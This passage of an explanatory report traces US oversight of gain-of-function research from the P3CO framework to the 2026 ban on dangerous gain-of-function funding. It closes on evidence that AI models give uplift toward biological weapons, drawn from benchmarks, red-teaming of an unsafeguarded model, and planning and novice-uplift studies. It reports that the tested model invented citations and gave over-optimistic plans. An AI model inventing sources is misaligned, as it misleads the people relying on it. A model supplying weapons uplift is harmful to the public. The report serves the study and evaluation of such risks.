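| From research, ordinary strain, better control | 0.4% | 40 million | 160,000 |
| From research, more dangerous strain, no better control | 0.06% | 2.5 billion | 1.5 million |
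| From research, more dangerous strain, better control | 0.04% | 1 billion | 400,000 |
| **Total** | **11.1%** | | **9.66 million** |

Without the research, the expected toll is 10% of 100 million, or 10 million deaths. The research saves 340,000 lives on average, so someone who wants to minimise expected deaths should allow it. A cautious person might instead compare the worst outcomes, which are 100 million deaths without the research and 2.5 billion with it. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would forbid the research.

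Selgelid did not fully endorse either rule. He pointed out that almost everyone would refuse a bet with a one-in-six chance of losing $100,000, even if it paid slightly more than it cost on average. Yet maximin would forbid research that was very likely to do enormous good if its worst outcome was even slightly worse than the alternative's. He thought it was legitimate to seek the best average outcome, to avoid the worst outcome, and to keep open the chance of a very good one, and that avoiding the worst might deserve more weight as the stakes rise. He added that policy in a democracy should arguably reflect the public's attitude to risk.

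The example also shows how exact the numbers would have to be. It gives the research a 1.1% chance of causing a pandemic. At 1.25%, divided among the outcomes in the same proportions, the research would cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody could estimate the real chance that precisely, and the published estimates for one kind of laboratory differed about 40-million-fold.

An appeal to precaution doesn't remove the difficulty either. The weak form of the precautionary principle is only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm, which both sides could accept. The strongest form forbids any action that might cause serious harm. Selgelid cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that such a rule gives no guidance, because inaction may also cause serious harm. For example, a ban on flu research might prevent the development of a vaccine. Under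 a more workable version, officials would try to avoid catastrophes that are likely enough to take seriously. Someone would then have to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe and what probability is high enough to act on, and a risk-benefit study cannot set those thresholds.

Selgelid proposed that officials judge each project on eight considerations:

- the importance of the question;
- the balance of benefits and risks;
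- efforts to minimise the risks;
- how manageable the remaining risks are;
- fairness to those who bear them;
- democratic decision-making;
- the quality of the evidence;
- international acceptance.

He wanted a project to be graded on each criterion, with the total placing it somewhere between praiseworthy and unacceptable. HHS later chose the opposite design, a list of conditions that a project must meet.

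### What did the NSABB recommend in May 2016?

NSABB met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its report, according to its *Meeting Summary* (2016). The board found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks that might be significant enough to need additional oversight. An experiment belonged to this subset if it could produce a pathogen that was highly transmissible and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and that was also highly virulent and likely to cause significant illness or death.

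The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarises the board's three recommendations in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). First, experts from several disciplines should review such experiments before anyone funds them, and federal and institutional oversight should continue afterwards. Second, a transparent advisory body that involves the public should help evaluate the policy. Third, the government should consider how to oversee all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever funds it.

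This settled two disagreements, at least for US policy. Critics had wanted more than the ordinary checks on how laboratories handle dangerous microbes, and the board agreed that someone should review the riskiest experiments before they began. Defenders had complained that the pause covered useful work that posed little danger to the public, and the board agreed that most gain-of-function research did not need this extra review. The pause had covered danger to any mammal, whereas the board's test was based on danger to people.

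But the board's finding did not establish how likely an accidental pandemic was or how many lives the research might save. It also left reviewers to decide how confident they had to be, before an experiment, that it would produce such a pathogen. The board had moved the argument about danger from a whole field to individual proposals, so reviewers would have to predict a result that the experiment was meant to discover.

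### How did the P3CO framework work?

On 9 January 2017 the White House science office recommended that agencies set up a review process if they wanted to fund experiments that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. According to HHS, an agency that followed the recommendations could lift its funding pause. HHS adopted its framework that December, and on 19 December NIH announced in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) that researchers could again receive funding for the work. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of January 2022, HHS appeared to be the only agency that had created such a process and the only one that had reported funding gain-of-function research.

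HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that meets both parts of the NSABB's test: it is likely to spread uncontrollably among people and likely to cause significant illness or death. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The starting virus therefore did not have to be dangerous to people, as long as the enhanced one would be.

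HHS excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous they might be. It also excluded changes that scientists made during surveillance or vaccine production, such as growing a flu strain that multiplies quickly in a factory. A proposal went through these steps:

1. Independent reviewers judged whether the science was sound.
2. The funding agency decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
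3. If so, the agency referred the proposal to an HHS review group, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. The group, which was supposed to include specialists in science, safety, security, law, ethics and public health, judged the proposal against eight criteria.
5. The group recommended funding, refusal, or funding with changes to the experiments or extra precautions.
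6. The funding agency made the final decision, wrote any conditions into the award, and reported the decision to HHS and the White House science office.

The review group could examine only what an agency sent it, and the agency did not have to follow the group's advice. In practice the agency was NIH, specifically NIAID, the institute that had awarded the original H5N1 grants.

#### The eight criteria

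A project had to satisfy all of these:

- independent experts have found the research scientifically sound;
- the pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the potential benefits to society justify the potential risks;
- no safer method could answer the same question equally well;
- the researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely and respond quickly to accidents;
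- the researchers are expected to communicate the results responsibly;
- the form of funding allows continued oversight;
- the research is ethically justifiable.

The review group was to recommend against funding any proposal that failed even one of these conditions. HHS thus turned considerations much like Selgelid's into requirements, which made it harder for a very promising project to compensate for a poor safety record. But several of the conditions are matters of degree, such as whether benefits justify risks, and HHS did not say how large a risk was too large, so the dispute over thresholds moved into the review group.

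The second criterion counts danger in a project's favour, presumably because nobody should create a hazardous virus to study a threat that could never arise outside a laboratory.

Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, argued in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018) that the fourth criterion, on safer methods, doesn't account for how different experiments can serve the same values. A researcher who asks which mutations make H7N9 flu airborne may have no substitute for making an airborne virus, but a vaccine project that never studies those mutations might save as many lives in a flu pandemic at less risk. So a researcher could satisfy the criterion by defining the question narrowly.

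#### Where the burden of proof lay

HHS told the review group to take extra care with seven kinds of result, including drug resistance, the ability to evade immunity and a change in the hosts a pathogen can infect. The list closely resembles the Fink committee's, but expecting one of these results was not enough to trigger a review. Under P3CO, a project that would make a virus resistant to drugs went to the review group only if officials first predicted that the work would involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

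The framework therefore combined two standards of evidence. A proposal followed the ordinary route to funding unless an official foresaw the danger and referred it for review. This is close to a rule-in standard, although referral required a prediction rather than proof. Only referred projects had to satisfy every review criterion, which is closer to a rule-out standard.

### What happened to the four projects?

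ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists the projects and their outcomes.

| Project | Referred | Review group's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu viruses become airborne | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; funding has since ended |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; funding ended in August 2020 |
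| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | Official accounts differ | NIAID funded only the parts without enhanced pathogens, until March 2021 |
| Unnamed project, mostly on enhanced pathogens | 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | No funding |

Reviewers had approved the science of the first two projects in 2013, and NIH had redirected their money to other research when the pause began, so officials already knew about them. The framework therefore led to only two referrals of projects that nobody had already flagged, one in 2019 and one in 2024.

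ASPR now says the review group found the 2019 project's enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. An earlier HHS account says the group found part of that work acceptable with additional precautions, and that NIAID then chose to fund alternative approaches. GAO and the Congressional Research Service gave accounts similar to the earlier one. Their accounts date from closer to the decision, though both offices may have relied on what HHS told them.

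In both accounts, NIAID did not pay for the risky experiments. If the later account is right, the group stopped a dangerous project in its second year of work. If the earlier one is right, the group recommended funding for at least part of every project it saw before 2024, and NIAID was more cautious than the reviewers. HHS did not publish the group's deliberations, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

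The four cases show that the review changed what the government paid for. NIAID added the group's recommended conditions, including extra reporting, to the first two awards, and GAO confirmed this from the grant documents. The enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two projects received no funding. The cases reveal little about projects that researchers withdrew or never proposed because of the review. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on withdrawals. Such data might have shown that the framework had a larger effect than its caseload suggests.

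### GAO's criticism of the trigger

GAO examined the framework between September 2021 and January 2023. It used five tests it had developed for fields where accidents are rare but severe, such as nuclear safety: whether overseers can carry out reviews, work openly, have enough expertise, are independent of those they oversee, and can enforce their requirements. It found shortcomings in the first two.

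The main problem was the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had not defined. An expert told GAO that it could mean a project was more likely than not to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, whereas others might take it to mean the project was certain to. On either reading, an official could decline to refer an experiment with a 20% chance of creating such a pathogen, though that chance is surely enough to justify a review if the pathogen could kill millions.

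The definition of the pathogen adds to the uncertainty because it uses the word "likely" four times. Suppose an official thinks a modified virus has a 60% chance of being highly transmissible and, independently, a 60% chance of being highly virulent. Each property is likely, but the chance that the virus has both is only 36%. The framework does not make clear whether the official should refer such a project. It cites the NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that these repeat the definition without making it more specific.

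Officials disagreed about whether the criteria needed to be clearer. HHS and CDC officials conceded that the wording left room for interpretation and that more clarity would help, while NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate. Yet NIAID, an NIH institute, had written its own guidance for staff on when to refer a project, which GAO took as a sign that the criteria were not clear enough. To NIAID's credit, the guidance told staff to err on the side of referring projects, but it was one institute's internal practice, and another agency could have read the same criteria more narrowly.

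GAO could not judge the reviewers' expertise because HHS did not disclose their identities or qualifications. The group's chair said secrecy protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process, and HHS officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted that some information was sensitive but thought HHS could publish the members' fields of expertise and explain how they applied the criteria. Some of this information emerged later, when Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) drew on their experience of the federal reviews in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* and described a multidisciplinary board that included a bioethicist.

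HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations to define the phrase and publish more about the reviews. It said it was waiting for further advice from the NSABB, which was already reviewing the framework. The board reached a similar view about the definition. In an early 2023 draft, it warned that too much emphasis on pathogens that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent "could result in overlooking some research", according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. A virus that spreads easily can kill many people even if it kills few of those it infects. The board also wanted to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible.

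#### Research outside the framework

Work without HHS funding never came before the review group, despite the 2016 advice to look beyond federally funded research. When GAO asked, White House officials could not say how much enhanced-pathogen research private funders supported.

A separate programme for select agents did cover private laboratories, but only for pathogens on its list. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned experiments that could enhance SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus was not on the list, because listing it would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories testing patients. That November the CDC listed only hybrids made by adding genetic material from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2. Scientists could tell exactly what the list covered, which they could not do with P3CO's trigger, but the CDC had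 to learn of this danger from an official who volunteered the information before it could list it.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research organisation, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would begin to infect people. Its partners included scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. After COVID-19 appeared, critics argued that the 2014 pause should have applied to the project and that HHS should have reviewed it under P3CO. NIH maintained that the project did not meet the criteria for either policy.

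According to GAO, NIH officials said that nobody had shown that these newly found bat viruses could infect people, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not expect the planned experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people. This reading is defensible, because the definition requires a likely danger. But applying the trigger this way made research on a virus scientists knew little about easier to fund than research on one they knew to be dangerous, even though the grant's purpose was to find out whether such viruses threatened people.

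In its second annual report, EcoHealth said that it had built chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different SARS-like viruses. NIH staff flagged this and added a special condition to the third year's award. The researchers had to stop that work if a chimera grew faster than the virus it was built on by more than a specified amount. Officials told GAO that they chose growth as the measure because they had no data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. Faster growth would give NIH a reason to look again, though it would not prove that a chimera was dangerous to people.

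This trigger was in some ways better than P3CO's. A laboratory could measure growth, two people would probably agree about whether the result had passed the limit, and the work would stop before anyone had shown that the virus could harm people. But NIH had to learn of the result from the organisation it was funding, which depended on its partners. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a finding that should have led to a further review. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had reported the data.

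NIH also concluded that EcoHealth had failed to monitor its partners adequately, and it ended that part of the grant. Such a failure was hard for NIH to notice because, according to GAO, NIH referred grant holders to biosafety standards without monitoring whether they complied, and it learned about results mainly from periodic progress reports. Nobody outside the project was measuring the viruses. The case concerns how well NIH could enforce its own condition and is not evidence about how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

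### Were four projects too few?

The framework's defenders answer that HHS meant it to catch very few projects. The NSABB had found that only a small subset of the research needed extra review, and HHS wrote the definition to match. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they had not funded any research of this kind. On the defenders' view, a high caseload would have been a sign that officials had repeated the mistake of the pause, which stopped about 20 projects, several of which soon received exemptions.

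The comparison with the pause partly supports this defence. Only two of the paused projects came back for review under P3CO, as one would expect if most of the others had never risked producing a human pandemic virus. But some of the others may have ended or changed during the three years without funding, so the drop to two does not measure how much narrower the new definition was.

The number of referrals would also be low if officials were missing projects. GAO did not identify any proposal that NIH should have referred under P3CO but had not. It complained that HHS could not know whether there were any, because the department saw only the proposals NIH referred and nobody had defined what should lead to a referral. NIH had a careful internal procedure, in which a programme officer and then a committee examined proposals, but HHS did not see their decisions against referral.

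An audit could have helped to decide between these explanations. HHS could have given independent reviewers a random sample of the flu and coronavirus proposals that NIAID had not referred, and asked how many they would have sent to the review group. GAO instead examined the documents for the two approved flu projects and the EcoHealth grant. A sample would have to be large to be reassuring. If reviewers found no missed projects among 250 proposals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of thumb used for laboratories with no recorded infections. At that rate, 1,000 proposals would include 12 missed projects, three times as many as the review group saw in seven years.

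## Why did case-by-case review give way to a funding ban?

In 2023 the US government's advisers were still trying to improve the system for judging risky experiments one at a time. By July 2026 the government had refused to fund a whole category of them. Nobody had settled how likely a laboratory was to cause a pandemic, but critics had stopped trusting the agencies that ran the reviews, COVID-19 had made laboratory accidents a political issue, and a new administration had taken office.

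### The 2023 advice and the 2024 policy

The NSABB finished its own examination of P3CO in March 2023, two months after GAO published its criticisms. The board still wanted officials to judge each project on its merits, but to review more projects. It proposed that an experiment could need review if it was likely to make a pathogen even moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, and the result would seriously threaten public health or national security. The board also recommended ending P3CO's blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and merging the separate oversight systems for DURC and enhanced pathogens.

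In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy that combined the two systems. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The policy also addressed GAO's main complaint by defining "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had left undefined in 2017. Universities began preparing for the wider rules. The university association COGR explained that they were especially eager to see NIH's plan for applying the rules because NIH funded most of the research concerned.

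Critics thought the new policy left the main weakness in place. The magazine Reason (2025) objected that funding agencies such as NIH would still decide which experiments needed tougher scrutiny. An agency that wants a project to succeed has an incentive to conclude that nobody else needs to examine it. Reason also claimed that the P3CO panel had let almost every project proceed without modification. The outcomes of the four projects contradict that claim, but the objection about who decides doesn't depend on it.

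Some of these critics wanted a body outside the funding agencies. In January 2025, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues proposed one in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*. In March, according to GAO, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills for an independent board that would approve or reject federal funding for high-risk research. A Senate bill introduced in February would have gone further by denying federal research grants to institutions that did certain gain-of-function work. A funding ban was therefore under discussion before the 2024 policy was due to start.

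### What did the dispute over COVID-19 add?

The origin of COVID-19 remained unknown. Some American intelligence agencies thought people had probably caught the virus from an animal, others thought a laboratory accident was more likely, and most of those that took a view had low confidence in it.

Politicians nevertheless discussed the pandemic's origin and laboratory oversight together. The record of *Senate Hearing 118-376* includes an intelligence assessment of the origin, the 2024 policy and GAO's report on P3CO. The dispute also damaged NIAID, the institute that had run most of the case-by-case reviews. The Trump administration removed its director in March 2025, and several other leaders were later transferred or asked to resign. UA.News' *John Powers III to become NIAID director*, citing the health news outlet STAT, links the scrutiny of the institute to the president's dissatisfaction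 with Anthony Fauci, its former head, and to unconfirmed allegations that NIAID-funded research in China helped create the virus.

Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would have shown that an accident could start a pandemic, and would have made risk estimates as low as Fouchier's very hard to defend. But it would have counted against gain-of-function experiments specifically only if scientists had altered the virus, because a worker can also catch a natural virus from a field sample. Proof of a natural origin would not have shown that the experiments were safe. Without proof of either origin, nobody could use COVID-19 to calculate an accident rate. COVID-19 also reminded officials how much harm a pandemic can do, which is a reason to tolerate less risk but not evidence that the risk is higher.

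Not all supporters of the ban claim that the evidence changed. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks the biosafety risks "haven't changed since 2012", though he considers deliberate misuse harder to predict now because of international tensions. He recalls that fears of a laboratory leak greatly increased concern, but "nothing much happened in the US" at first. He credits the new leadership at NIH in 2025 with the change in policy.

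### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed the order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the order told the White House science office to do four things:

- have agencies immediately end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight;
- have them suspend funding for such research in the United States, at least until a new policy was ready;
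- revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days;
- develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for the work and withdrew its plan for applying the 2024 policy. In June it told grant holders that it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

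In 2025, as in 2014, officials stopped the funding before writing the rules. But the 2014 pause was meant to give them time to study whether the research was worth its risks, and the 2025 order required no such study. The order had already classed the research as dangerous, so officials only had to decide which experiments belonged in that class.

### What does the 2026 policy prohibit?

The U.S. Government defined dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by two conditions, and a project must meet both. First, it must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

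- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The first outcome also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

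Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of this list goes back to the Fink report. The Fink committee wanted such experiments reviewed. In 2026 the government made the same kinds of result grounds for refusing funding, but kept a review for less certain cases.

| Category | Link to a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF research | The project seeks it, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it | Prohibited |
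| Potential DGOF research | The project "could potentially result" in it | Allowed only after an independent body reviews the project to make sure it is not DGOF research |

#### How likely must the outcome be?

The policy's definition of having "the potential" requires experts in the relevant science to expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They do not need "high confidence" that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome does not count if it is highly unlikely. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words, so this part of the standard stayed much the same when the administration changed.

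However, the government did not define "substantial risk", the phrase that decides whether a project is banned or merely reviewed. Suppose experts think an experiment has a 20% chance of making a bat virus able to infect people. That risk is surely non-trivial, so the project needs at least a review. One official could call it substantial and refuse the money, while another could send the same proposal to the review body. Vague wording in P3CO made it unclear whether anyone outside the funding agency would look at a project, but in the 2026 policy it affects whether a project can go ahead at all.

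The second condition is also easier to meet than P3CO's test, which covered only likely human pandemic pathogens. The new policy's examples of significant consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. It is enough that the research "could" have these effects. The policy also applies to any biological agent, including some that infect only plants, whereas the first DURC policy had a list of 15 agents and toxins.

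The 2014 pause interrupted research that adapted the MERS virus to mice. Such work deliberately changes the virus's host range, so it meets the first condition. The ban therefore covers it unless officials decide that the adapted virus could not do serious damage to society.

Under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. The footnote has little effect on the ban unless they do this when deciding whether a project counts as DGOF research, which would mean judging benefits case by case again.

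#### What can the review body approve?

The new body has a narrower task than the P3CO reviewers, who could approve work expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Researchers must write a risk mitigation plan that includes changes to the experiment "to ensure no DGOF research will be conducted". Better containment may make a project safer, but an experiment that seeks a prohibited result remains ineligible for funding.

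Agency heads can request a faster review, completed within 30 days, in a declared public health or agricultural emergency or for work critical to national security. But unlike the 2014 pause, the policy does not explicitly let them exempt a project from the ban.

### Computational and private research

Under the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research, scientists may use federal money to design a dangerous virus on a computer, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk research from purely technological studies.

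The ban depends on whether the funded scientists plan to make the agent, not on how useful their design would be to someone else. This protects a great deal of harmless modelling, and a computer file cannot infect a laboratory worker. It deals less well with misuse, because someone else might build the virus from the design. The government recognised this kind of danger elsewhere in the policy by listing an "information hazard" among the possible significant consequences.

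The ban also excludes privately funded research. According to the policy, stopping that research would need further legislation, and an interagency group is to explore the options. Universities and companies that receive federal life-science funding must look for DGOF research paid for by others and report it each year to their main federal funder. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them may affect their chances of getting federal money later. A private company can therefore still do an experiment that NIH is barred from funding, unless another law, such as the rules on select agents, prevents it.

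### Who checks the researchers?

Researchers first assess their own proposals and confirm the assessment in writing. Their institution must certify the application, and the funding agency must check for anything they missed. The agency sends potential DGOF projects to a single government-wide review body but still makes the funding decision.

The label "independent third party" overstates this body's independence, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. It does improve on P3CO in other ways. The government must name the members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. Each year it may also audit up to 25% of the cases in which researchers said their work was not of concern. P3CO had no such check on projects that nobody referred. But because 25% is a maximum, the body could comply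 without auditing any cases.

The penalties are severe. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* adds that false certifications could bring claims under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained by deception. A researcher may also be punished for failing to recognise an unexpected DGOF result. Scientists who are unsure about a project therefore have good reason to declare it or choose a safer topic. Officials should expect to miss fewer projects than under P3CO, but also to see scientists give up more harmless work.

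### Is the ban justified?

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the policy by saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", Nextgov reports. Since 2017, reviewers had asked whether a particular project's benefits justified its risks. For DGOF research, the government has now answered no in advance. The policy includes no new estimate of accidents, misuse or benefits to support that answer. The decision can still be reasonable for someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risks well enough to weigh them, and who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about losing some useful results.

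Wain-Hobson makes the stronger claim that the public benefits of DGOF research are "zero". He challenges its defenders to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine it helped produce. That is a fair challenge after 15 years of argument, but a lack of proven products doesn't show that the knowledge was useless for surveillance. He also argues that Fouchier and Kawaoka could have proved the same point by making a harmless virus transmissible. This criticism applies better to Fouchier, who began with wild H5N1, than to Kawaoka, whose hybrid did not kill ferrets.

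The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were too broad. In a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it said that shutting down the work they cover "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness".

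The government responds that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the work behind those products resembles the listed outcomes. For example, a company testing an antiviral drug may grow a virus in the drug's presence to see how resistance develops. Resistance is a listed outcome, so the decision again depends on whether the resulting virus could cause significant harm.

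The epidemiologist Ian Lipkin and the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff also defended gain-of-function research in an August 2026 newspaper article. Wain-Hobson quotes their arguments that researchers already bore a heavy burden of proof and that expertise disperses once laboratories close. He replies that they confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, which is the only kind banned. But his reply depends on officials being able to tell the two apart before an experiment, which ASM doubts.

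In September RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt an objective and transparent method with defined criteria for DGOF research. The U.S. Government had said that the policy replaced "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". RAND's proposal suggests that the standard still needed work before reviewers could be expected to apply it consistently. The working paper, which may not have been formally peer reviewed, proposes a way to make these decisions but does not test whether reviewers would agree.

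### Were the deadlines met?

The executive order's 120-day deadline for the policy expired on 2 September 2025. The White House science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy set further deadlines, counted from that day.

| Task | Deadline | Position on 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review body | 18 October 2026 | No public sign that they had done so |
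| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 17 November 2026 | No sign of guidance from NIH |
| Institutions set up review committees | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The evidence for the first two entries is indirect. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the policy as a future change and advised researchers to watch for agency guidance. The list was otherwise up to date, with NIH notices from as late as 16 November, but it did not mention a review body. This suggests that both deadlines passed without result, though a university's list could omit an announcement or another agency's work.

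The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing guidance. Its opening section allows 180 days, but its implementation section allows 120, the figure that *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) and NIH both use. The 180-day deadline would fall on 16 January 2027, the day by which institutions must have their committees ready.

These delays matter because the 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that all work already flagged as potentially dangerous remains paused until then. The suspension therefore stops projects that the new body might approve as well as those it would have to reject.

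## How strong is the evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons?

There is good evidence that AI models help people answer questions and solve computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. The evidence that models help people succeed in a laboratory is much weaker. The decisive experiment would be to ask people to build a weapon with and without a model, but that would be unethical. Researchers therefore study substitutes, much as flu scientists used ferrets in place of people. The substitutes range from written tests to eight weeks of laboratory work, and some leave out more of an attacker's task than others.

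### Knowledge tests

The simplest test is to give a model and human experts the same questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems that come up in virus laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while the leading model answered 43.8%. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the virologists. Models have improved since then, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 56% for Claude Mythos 5.

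Low scores on such tests are more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer an expert's questions is unlikely to help much with the work, so the tests could reassure developers while models scored below experts. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests. A high score doesn't settle whether a model provides uplift, because the tests don't involve a person using it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

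Some newer tests require AI to do more than answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps, on tasks that combine biology with programming. The agents performed as well as human experts. An OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA, so digital skill can produce a physical result when a machine handles the materials.

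Models do less well when they must decide which experiments to run. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which uses simulations of real laboratories, the strongest model averaged less than 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, was accepting an explanation without a test that could rule out the alternatives. This weakness would matter less to someone copying a known method than to someone trying to invent a new one.

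### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers are specialists who try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it would be. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a version without the usual safeguards to its own panels of red-teamers and to one from the consultancy Deloitte. Two biologists rated the model as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. But reviewers also found that it overcomplicated designs, invented citations and offered optimistic plans that it revised or withdrew when challenged. Some of its errors would have ruined the work if nobody had caught them.

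Red-teamers can follow a model's advice through a long conversation, which isn't possible with a multiple-choice test. But the experts relied on their own experience to judge how much the model helped, with no comparison group working without it, and they graded the feasibility of their own scenarios. They also had skills that a novice lacks. When a biologist notices a fatal error and asks for a correction, the final plan reflects her knowledge as well as the model's.

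### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, participants write a plan for an attack or a similar project and judges score it. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour, but no group did the same exercise with only a search engine. Chan and colleagues summarise two later studies that made this comparison. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference in how workable attack plans were with and without a chatbot. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

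By 2025 the results were less reassuring. Anthropic had decided that a score of 80% in its planning trial would indicate a substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse. According to CSIS, one employee scored 91% with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the average was below 80%. A single high score may be luck, but an average can understate the risk, because an attack needs only one capable person or group, and the best users may gain far more than typical ones.

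To evaluate Mythos 5, Anthropic asked five teams of three to plan a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of specialist-level help came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that comparable plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

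Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The ranking alone is weak evidence for that. If all six teams had been equally good, the generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The graders also guessed the time saved rather than measuring it. The result is still suggestive, because two of the specialists were among the world's leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it.

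### Computer-based tasks for novices

The best evidence that AI helps novices with computer-based biology tasks comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared how novices did on eight sets of biology problems with either several AI models or only the internet. Ten participants from outside science alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each in one condition and worked on long tasks for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

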